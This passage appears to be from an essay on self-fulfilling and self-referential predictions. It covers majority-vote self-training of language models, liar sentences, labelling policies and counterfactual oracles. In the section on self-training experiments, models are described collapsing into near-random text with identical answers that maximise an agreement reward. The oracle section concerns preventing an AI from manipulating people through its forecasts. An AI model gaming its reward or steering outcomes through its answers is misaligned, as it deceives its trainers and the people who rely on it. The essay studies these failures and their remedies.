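An agent that doesn't already know how the world responds to its probabilities has to learn this from experience, and Demski is pessimistic about whether it can. The agent sees only outcomes, not f(p) itself, and only for the forecasts it adopts.

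Suppose the agent gives some weight to the true response function f and the rest to a false one, in which the chance of a run lies halfway between the forecast and 0.9. If the false function has a weight above about 0.16, the weighted average of the two has only one fixed point, 0.9. The agent forecasts 0.9, and 90% of the banks have runs. Both functions predict this rate at that forecast, so the evidence favours neither and the weights stay the same. The agent never finds out that a forecast of 0.1 would also have been accurate.

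One reader objected that the agent could explore by forecasting 0.1 for a while. The false belief implies that 50% of the banks would then have runs, but only 10% would, so the false belief would soon lose its weight. Demski replied that the theory does not allow this experiment. With a weight of 0.2 on the false belief, the agent thinks that a forecast of 0.1 would lead to a run with probability 0.18, so it would have to publish a number it considers wrong. The reader also compared the problem to never learning what would happen if one did a handstand under a full moon with a burning banknote between one's toes. No agent tests every action it considers pointless. Demski accepted the comparison and called the difficulty a fact of life, but said it makes the theory less attractive.

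The agent can learn more when its forecast is close to a fixed point but not on it. Demski proposes rewarding the beliefs that pull the forecast towards what then happens. If the bank forecast is 0.15, the chance of a run is about 0.125, so beliefs that pull the forecast down towards 0.1 gain weight on average. If the forecast is 0.62, the chance of a run is about 0.624, so beliefs that pull it back towards 0.6 lose weight on average. Demski concludes, in what he presents as a sketch and not a proof, that an agent can learn attracting fixed points but not repelling ones.

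Another reader saw nothing wrong with that restriction and gave an example in which it does no harm. An agent watches two systems and believes that it controls one of them while the other is a fair coin, but does not know which is which. In the controlled system, if the agent predicts "up" with probability x, the actual probability is

1/2 + 1/2 × ∛(2x − 1).

This function has attracting fixed points at 0 and 1 and a repelling one at 1/2. If the agent is only half convinced that it controls a system, it averages this response with that of a fair coin, which still leaves a fixed point at about 0.68. If the agent adopts that prediction and does control the system, "up" happens about 85% of the time, which strengthens its conviction. If the system is a coin, "up" happens half the time, and the agent learns that it has no control. Replacing the cube root with a cube makes 1/2 attracting and the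 ends repelling. The only fixed point for a half-convinced agent is then 1/2, so it never tries anything that would reveal its control.

The restriction does no harm in the bank example, because the best fixed point is attracting. Demski worries that in other cases the attracting fixed points may be terrible and the repelling ones excellent. He imagines a news network that publishes only accurate forecasts of bank runs and, where several would be accurate, picks the one with the fewest runs. If about 5% more runs happen than the network forecasts, honest reporters keep raising their forecasts and more banks keep failing. The network could tell its reporters to lower every forecast by 10%, but the forecasts would no longer be honest probabilities, and viewers who noticed could add the 10% back.

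### Majority votes as labels

Something close to a truth-teller appears in ordinary machine learning when a model supplies its own labels. People who train language models have many math problems without verified answers. They can ask the model the same question many times and use its most common answer as the label, which is called majority voting. This is useful because the most common answer is usually right more often than a single answer.

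Consider a question with two possible answers, yes and no, and let p be the probability that the model says yes. If the trainer draws one answer and uses it as the label, the response function is f(p) = p, as in Greaves's example. If the trainer draws three answers and takes the majority, the label is yes with probability

f(p) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³.

The fixed points are 0, 1/2 and 1. The slope is 0 at 0 and 1, which makes them attracting, and 1.5 at 1/2, which makes it repelling. If each round of training replaces p with f(p), a model that starts at 0.6 moves to 0.648, 0.716, 0.803, 0.899 and 0.972 over five rounds. A model that starts at 0.4 reaches 0.028 after five rounds. As the number of answers grows, the response function approaches a jump at 1/2, which is the response function of a truth-teller with threshold 0.5.

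Whether training helps therefore depends on whether the model was already more likely to be right than wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, prove this for questions with two possible answers. If the model is right with probability ρ, the chance that the majority of m answers differs from the answer that the model favours is at most

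e^(−2m(ρ − 1/2)²).

With 501 answers, the majority is right more than 99.99% of the time if ρ = 0.6 and wrong more than 99.99% of the time if ρ = 0.4. More samples reduce chance errors but make systematic errors more certain, and a trainer who has only the model's answers generally cannot tell which questions have systematic errors.

When a question has many possible answers, the correct one can win with much less than half the votes if the wrong answers are scattered. Having more possible answers also creates more fixed points. A problem whose answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 has a thousand fixed points, one for each answer the model might give every time, and only one is correct.

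### Experiments on mathematics without answers

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tested how far a model can improve in this way. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. In each training step, the model answered each of 16 problems 32 times. An answer got a reward of 1 if it agreed with the majority for that problem and 0 otherwise. Training made the rewarded answers more likely. For comparison, the researchers trained the same model with the correct answers.

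They trained the model on three sets of problems: 12,000 from the MATH collection, 919 from past editions of AIME (an American mathematics competition), and 17,398 from DAPO, a harder collection. They tested it on problems from other competitions or later years. At its best, self-training roughly doubled the model's accuracy with every training set. With MATH or AIME problems, it about matched the best accuracy from training with correct answers. With DAPO problems, it reached about 75% of the final accuracy from training with correct answers.

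On DAPO, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while training with correct answers continued to improve the model. The reward rose suddenly as accuracy collapsed. The researchers read the outputs and found nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, which made the model's answers agree with each other perfectly. The same decline began on MATH when training went beyond two passes through the data.

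A calculation with a single p explains why a model's most common answer to one problem becomes its only answer, but not why the model gives the same answer to every problem. That can happen because the same weights produce every answer. Always giving the same answer is also a fixed point of majority voting, and it is easy to reach by changing shared weights.

Shafayat and colleagues also trained the model on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME test, without the answers. Its answers to almost every problem became nearly unanimous, but accuracy stayed high. Their training method compares each answer's reward with the average reward for the same problem, so once all 32 answers agree, they get equal rewards and the model stops changing. The researchers think that with so few problems, the model settles on the answers it already gives most often before training pushes it towards the shortcut.

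This helps to explain how a model can improve without new information. Suppose a predictor gives its most probable answer a probability of 0.8 on each of a thousand yes-or-no questions, and that answer is right on 800 of them. If the predictor draws its answers at random with these probabilities, it is right 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). After training on its own majority votes, it always gives its most probable answer and is right 80% of the time. A majority vote before training would have been just as accurate, because training did not change which answers were most probable. In the experiments, training on the test problems did improve the majority vote, though Shafayat and colleagues describe the gain as relatively limited.

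In the example, training also makes the predictor worse at giving probabilities, which is the purpose of a truth predictor. Before training, its probability of 0.8 was calibrated, with an average squared loss of 0.16. After training, its probabilities are all 0 or 1, and its loss is 0.2. A benchmark that only counts correct answers would show only that accuracy had risen.

Wang and colleagues compared several methods on five small models and six test sets, training on the test questions without their answers. They report the accuracy at the end of training, even if an earlier version was better. The following results are for TTRL, a method that uses plain majority votes.

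| Model | Test set | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH500 | 50.7% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | AMC | 46.8% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AIME 2025 | 6.1% | 17.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MMLU-Pro, mathematics | 39.5% | 10.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | AIME 2025 | 0.8% | collapsed |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AIME 2025 | 0.3% | collapsed |

In the last two cases, the model started with accuracy below 1%, and all four methods in the comparison collapsed. But low accuracy does not always lead to failure, as the third row shows, and moderate starting accuracy did not prevent the large loss in the fourth row. Accuracy does not measure whether the wrong answers are scattered or agree with one another.

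The choice of reward also mattered. Across 30 combinations of model and test set, TTRL collapsed in 3, and RENT, which rewards the model for being confident and takes no vote, collapsed in 11. Wang and colleagues' own method, which makes smaller changes when the vote is close, collapsed in 2 and equalled or beat the best of the other methods in 24. It reduces the damage from close votes, but not from a large majority for a wrong answer.

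*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the share of wrong majorities rises sharply with the difficulty of the problems, so they are most common where a trainer would most like help. It describes the same feedback loop, in which rewarding a wrong majority answer makes the majority larger, and the answer is then rewarded even more reliably. It proposes giving verified answers more weight in the vote, which adds evidence from outside the model's own answers.

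### Where the likeness ends

The problems in all these experiments have answers that do not depend on the model. If a model becomes certain that 91 is prime, its majority vote confirms this and its training loss is zero, but 91 is still 7 × 13. Only the label depends on the model's prediction here. With a truth-teller, the truth of the sentence also depends on the prediction. A predictor that gives a truth-teller probability 1 makes it true, so there is no separate fact for the prediction to get wrong.

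This difference explains why several remedies work for self-training. Shafayat and colleagues held back 1% of the DAPO problems, with their correct answers, and found that stopping training when accuracy on these problems peaked kept nearly all the gains on other tests. Such a test set would be useless for truth-tellers, because every correctly computed label would agree with a confident prediction, whichever prediction the predictor had learned.

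Shafayat and colleagues also took all the labels from the original model and kept them fixed during training. This prevented the collapse and gave about the same accuracy as updating the labels. For an ordinary problem, fixed labels remove the circularity because the model can no longer change the label by changing its answer. A label that was wrong at the start stays wrong, however. For a truth-teller about the predictor's current output, even a label that was right at the start may become wrong as the predictor changes.

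A third remedy was to train only on the easiest third of the DAPO problems. Shafayat and colleagues chose these either by how often the model was right or by how large its majorities were, which required no correct answers. Both methods prevented the collapse for three passes through the data, and accuracy came close to that of training on all of DAPO with correct answers. Selecting by majority works when agreement is a sign of correctness, but on a truth-teller, agreement among the model's answers shows only which fixed point it is approaching.

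Labels drawn from a predictor's own answers can even keep a trainer from noticing that a sentence is a liar. Suppose a predictor assigns probability 0.6 to its liar with threshold 0.3. The trainer samples yes-or-no answers from the predictor, with "yes" having probability 0.6, and uses the majority answer as the label. The label will usually be 1, so training will raise the prediction towards 1 and the measured loss will fall to zero. But the liar is false throughout, because the prediction is never below 0.3, so the true loss rises from 0.36 to 1. If the trainer had computed the label from the predictor's output, the prediction would have fallen to 0.3 and then kept crossing it.

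## Ways to assign a label

If a trainer recomputes the liar's label at every step, the prediction keeps crossing the threshold. If the labels come from the predictor's own votes, the trainer may never notice the liar. The trainer could also leave such sentences out, tie each one to a saved version of the predictor, withhold the label, train towards a probability instead of a truth value, or use only labels from cases where nobody saw the prediction. To compare these options, let the liar L be equivalent to "the predictor gives L a probability below 0.5", and the truth-teller H to "the predictor gives H a probability above 0.5".

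### Leaving the sentences out

Tarski's hierarchy of languages gives a rule for excluding sentences. Level-0 sentences do not mention the predictor. Level-1 sentences may mention its probabilities for level-0 sentences, and sentences on each higher level may mention its probabilities for sentences on the levels below. L mentions its own probability, so it would have to be on a higher level than itself. It therefore has no level, and the trainer drops it, along with H, which has the same problem. "The predictor gives '91 is prime' a probability below 0.1" is on level 1 and stays. Its label may change while the predictor is learning about 91, but it settles at 1 once the predictor's probability for "91 is prime" approaches 0.

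The rule also removes harmless sentences. "The predictor gives this sentence exactly 0.4" has one correct answer, 0, but it has no level either. A ban on all self-reference would remove more, such as "Jack is short", where "Jack" is the name of that sentence. Kripke sees nothing wrong with this example in *Outline of a Theory of Truth* (1975). Lajevardi and Salehi discuss a sentence equivalent to "the theory T proves or refutes this sentence". If T proves the sentence, the sentence is true, and T can prove this conditional. By Löb's theorem, T proves the sentence.

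Claims about each other are harder to assign to levels. In Kripke's example, Dean says that all of Nixon's utterances about Watergate are false, and Nixon says that everything Dean says about Watergate is false. Each claim would have to be on a higher level than the other. But if another of Dean's statements about Watergate is true, Nixon's claim is false, and we can evaluate Dean's claim by checking Nixon's other statements about Watergate. Two files of sentences cause the same difficulty if each ends with a summary of the predictor's answers to the other.

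For reasons like these, many philosophers think the hierarchy's drawbacks are too great, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011). Sher (2022), in *A new defense of Tarski's solution to the liar paradox*, replies that the hierarchy is not ad hoc, because it is justified by a principle about the inner structure of truth. That may answer the philosophical objection, but a trainer who adopts the hierarchy still loses the sentences it excludes.

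The hierarchy also fails to remove every liar, because arithmetic can define the output of a computable predictor. A version of L in pure arithmetic, with the program written out as a long statement about numbers, is on level 0 and passes the filter. A liar about arithmetical truth needs an extra word that the trainer can look for, because arithmetic cannot define arithmetical truth. Kripke noticed that Tarski's own hierarchy similarly allows a truth-teller on its lowest level, because arithmetic can define truth for a limited class of its sentences.

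Every filter either lets some liars through or drops some sentences with ordinary labels. For any program M, there is a sentence equivalent to "M halts, and the predictor gives this sentence a probability below 0.5". If M halts, the sentence is a liar. If M runs forever, the sentence is false, whatever probability the predictor gives it. A filter that always distinguished these cases would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

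Theories of truth face a similar limit. Paul Horwich proposed keeping every instance of Tarski's equivalence that does not lead to a liar-like contradiction. Vann McGee showed that there are uncountably many maximal consistent sets of instances and that no algorithm can list any of them (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

A user can still ask about a sentence that was excluded from training. The predictor's answer to L then depends on whatever it happened to learn from other sentences.

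### Frozen versions

The trainer can save each version of the predictor and replace "the predictor" in every such sentence with a version number. L₇ is then equivalent to "version 7 gives L₇ a probability below 0.5". If version 7 gives L₇ a probability of 0.62, L₇ is permanently false, and version 8 can train on the label 0 and learn it like any other fact. H₇ is true if version 7 gives it 0.62. These sentences resemble the ones about a particular day's price in logical induction, which are easy to label once that day has passed.

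The version number is essential. Suppose the sentence refers to "the current version", the trainer labels it by running the previous version, and training brings each new version to within 0.03 of its label.

| Version | Label used in training | Answer to L | Truth value of L for this version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.62 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.03 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.97 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.03 | 1 |

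From version 2 onwards, the second and fourth columns disagree. Each label was correct for the version that produced it and becomes wrong when the next version learns it. For H, the two columns agree because version 1 answers 0.62, so version 2 trains on the label 1 and makes H true again.

Averaging old labels makes the predictor's answers settle, but the truth value keeps changing. Treutlein and Hudson discuss a version of Stuart Armstrong's "backwards-facing oracle" that trains on the average of its past losses, and they show that it can converge only to fixed points. This result does not hold for discontinuous response functions. With averaged labels, the answer to L moves towards 0.5, which is not a fixed point, and the label keeps changing.

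Version numbers make every label correct, but no version can train on the label of its own liar, because that label doesn't exist until the version is finished. Suppose versions 1 to 7 all gave their own liars 0.5 or more, so L₁ to L₇ have label 0. If version 8 extends the pattern to L₈, it answers near 0, which makes L₈ true. Any other pattern would also lead it to a wrong answer. With truth-tellers, extending the pattern gives a correct answer. After seven labels of 1, version 8 is likely to answer near 1 to H₈, which makes H₈ true.

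The trainer also has to keep every version, or at least its recorded answers. More importantly, the policy changes the question. A user who asks the newest version about its own current answer is asking about a sentence that no trainer has had a label for yet.

### No label, or a third value

To withhold a label, the trainer can skip the sentence when computing the loss, so that the sentence doesn't train the predictor toward either answer. Alternatively, the trainer can add "no value" as a third answer and train the predictor to give it.

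Both methods require the trainer to find the sentences first. If the language has a symbol for the predictor, the trainer can replace the predictor's answer with 0 and then with 1, and check whether the label stays the same. This test fails on liar sentences in pure arithmetic, which have no such symbol to replace. It also misses pairs of sentences that are paradoxical only together.

The third value comes from theories with truth-value gaps, which distinguish between sentences that a single "no value" label would group together. Kripke calls a sentence paradoxical if it has no truth value in any fixed point of his construction, as with the ordinary liar. The ordinary truth-teller is not paradoxical, because some fixed points give it a value. "Either this sentence or its negation is true" is true in some fixed points and false in none. All three sentences lack a value in the smallest fixed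 point, so a trainer who used only that one would treat them alike.

The label "no value" is incorrect for L and H. Both are statements about a program that halts, so each is either true or false. If the predictor learns to answer "no value", it gives neither sentence a probability, so L and H are both false. The label still makes sense as an instruction to skip the sentence.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a gap theory also cannot count its own verdict, "the liar is not true", as true, because that would make the liar true again. Philosophers call it revenge when a proposed solution to a paradox produces a new one. The third answer, "no value", leads to the same problem for the predictor. Let R be equivalent to "the predictor answers R with 'no value' or with a probability below 0.5". If the predictor answers "no value", R is true. If it answers with a probability,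 R behaves like L.

### A probability as the target

A trainer can also replace the label with a number between 0 and 1, called a soft target, and penalise the squared distance between it and the predictor's output. The natural choice is a fixed point of the response function, which exists if that function is continuous. If a random draw decides the sentence, this target is also the true probability of label 1.

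L has no fixed point. We get 0.5 only if we fill in the jump in L's response function, as the proof for reflective functions does, or let the predictor randomise. The target 0.5 is therefore a consistent probability for L in a modified problem, not L's truth value, since L is false when a predictor answers exactly 0.5.

In practice, training leaves small errors. An answer of 0.49 makes L true, and an answer of 0.51 makes it false. In both cases the squared distance from the target is 0.0001, but the squared loss against the truth value is 0.2601. The training record would therefore show almost perfect performance on a sentence that the predictor cannot get right. The target of 0.5 still has some use, because no answer to L has a squared loss against the truth value below 0.25, and if the errors fall equally often on either side of 0.5, about half of a large set of sentences like L will be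 true.

H has the opposite problem, since 0 and 1 are both fixed points. Either target is correct once the predictor has learned it, so the trainer decides the truth value by choosing the target. A target of 0.5, which reflective functions also allow, is wrong once the predictor learns it, because 0.5 is not above 0.5 and H is therefore false.

*Underspecification of Oracle AI* raises the same question about event forecasts made by an oracle, a system that only answers questions. In one example, a high forecast of someone's chances of finding a partner makes that person seem desirable, and a low one suggests a hidden flaw, so several forecasts could be correct. The oracle would need good goals to choose the forecast that is better for humanity, but its designers wanted to avoid having to ensure that its goals were good. The essay suggests aiming for an oracle that ignores the consequences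 of its predictions.

### Labels from predictions that nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes such a design, called a counterfactual oracle, which is meant to prevent a powerful AI from manipulating people through its answers. The oracle forecasts a quantity F, such as a company's profit.

1. With some small probability, an erasure occurs. Nobody sees the answer, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule.
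2. Otherwise people read the answer, and the oracle gets a reward of 0 whatever happens.

Only erased answers earn a score, so the best answer is the expected value of F given an erasure. In symbols, if E is the erasure and o is the answer, then

E(F | E, o) = E(F | E),

where the E outside the brackets stands for expected value. The answer o drops out because nobody has read it. A proper scoring rule therefore rewards honesty again.

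Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network and 26 fictional companies. If a forecast was erased so that nobody saw it, the companies' profits were 25, 24 and so on down to 0. If the forecast was published, the profit was 70% of the original figure plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 would therefore earn 7.8 after a published forecast of 6, and the accurate published forecast would be 10.5. The network trained only on erased forecasts, and its error fell to zero on those but not on published ones. Once the erased forecasts are exact, each published forecast is too low by 30% of its value, which gives a mean squared error of about 19 over the 26 companies.

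So the labels are true of a world without the forecast, not of the world where people read it. This can be what users want. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that forecasts of risks should make themselves false, because people ask about a danger in order to prevent it.

The basic idea has several versions. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws it as a diagram with two copies of the world, where only the copy without a reader affects the reward. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* keeps the erasures inside the system's planning model, so no real answer has to be erased. *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) reports that a simple sequence predictor can replace the reward-maximising system, which brings the method closer to ordinary training on labels.

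The method only works if someone can check the outcome after an erasure. To ask whether a medical treatment works, for example, people must test the treatment even when they haven't seen the forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn against asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure. The first oracle might predict that people will read the second one's answer, and would then forecast a world where people still react to a forecast.

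### Why hiding the answer does not change L

Hiding a forecast works because it keeps the forecast from affecting the outcome. If no depositor reads a newspaper's forecast of a bank run, the chance of a run doesn't depend on that forecast.

L has no such chain, because it is about the number that a program computes when given L as input. If the program computes 0.62, L is false even if the trainer deletes the number before anyone sees it. The expected label given an erasure and an answer o is still 1 for o below 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so o does not drop out of the equation. A trainer who scores only one answer in a hundred has the same problem with a hundredth of the data. H's hidden labels likewise still match whichever side of 0.5 the predictor is on. Running another copy of the program doesn't help either, since L is about the output that every copy computes.

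Hiding makes a difference if the sentence is about publication. Let L′ be equivalent to "the trainer publishes a probability below 0.5 for L′". After an erasure the trainer publishes nothing, so L′ is false and its label is 0 whatever the predictor computed. The predictor learns to answer 0, but L′ is true when the trainer publishes that answer. For the matching truth-teller, the hidden label is also 0, and publishing 0 keeps that sentence false. The policy therefore gives both sentences stable labels, but the label for L′ is wrong whenever anyone can read the answer.

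Armstrong and O'Rourke give a test for identifying questions that do not need an erasure. A question is "top answer preserving" if the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle gives one. "7 + 5 = 12" passes, and so does "the predictor gives this sentence exactly 0.4", for which 0 is best either way. L fails because it is false if the predictor gives no answer, so 0 would fit best, but the best answer the predictor can give under the squared loss is 0.5. H fails because answering adds 1 as another best answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider the worst questions to be those where an oracle can make something likely just by predicting it, and H is the extreme case.

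### The policies side by side

In the table, judgements in italics come from the sources named above. The others follow from the response functions of L and H.

| Policy | Is the label true? | Is it stable under retraining? | Cost | What the predictor learns about itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude by level | L and H get no label | Yes, for most remaining sentences | *Loses harmless sentences and mutual claims*; misses liars in pure arithmetic | Its answers to lower-level sentences |
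| Number each version | Yes | Yes | Requires old versions or their answers; the newest version has no labels for its own sentences | How earlier versions answered |
| Label "the current version" from the previous one | L: no, once learned; H: yes | L: no; H: yes | Each label for L is out of date | For L, the opposite of the truth |
| Skip the sentence | No label | Nothing to change | The answer is untrained | Nothing |
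| Train on "no value" | No, L and H are both false | Yes | *Allows revenge sentences* | Which sentences resemble L and H |
| Soft target | L: no; H: yes for 0 or 1, once learned | The target is, but small errors change the truth of L | *Someone must choose when several predictions are valid* | That its answer to L is near 0.5, but not on which side |
| Hidden answers, for events | *Yes if nobody reads the forecast, but not always after publication* | *Yes, the answer does not affect it* | *Few scored answers, and someone must check the outcome* | Nothing about its influence on readers |
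| Hidden answers, for L and H | Yes, for the answer just given | L: no; H: yes | Less data and no benefit | The same as from ordinary labels |
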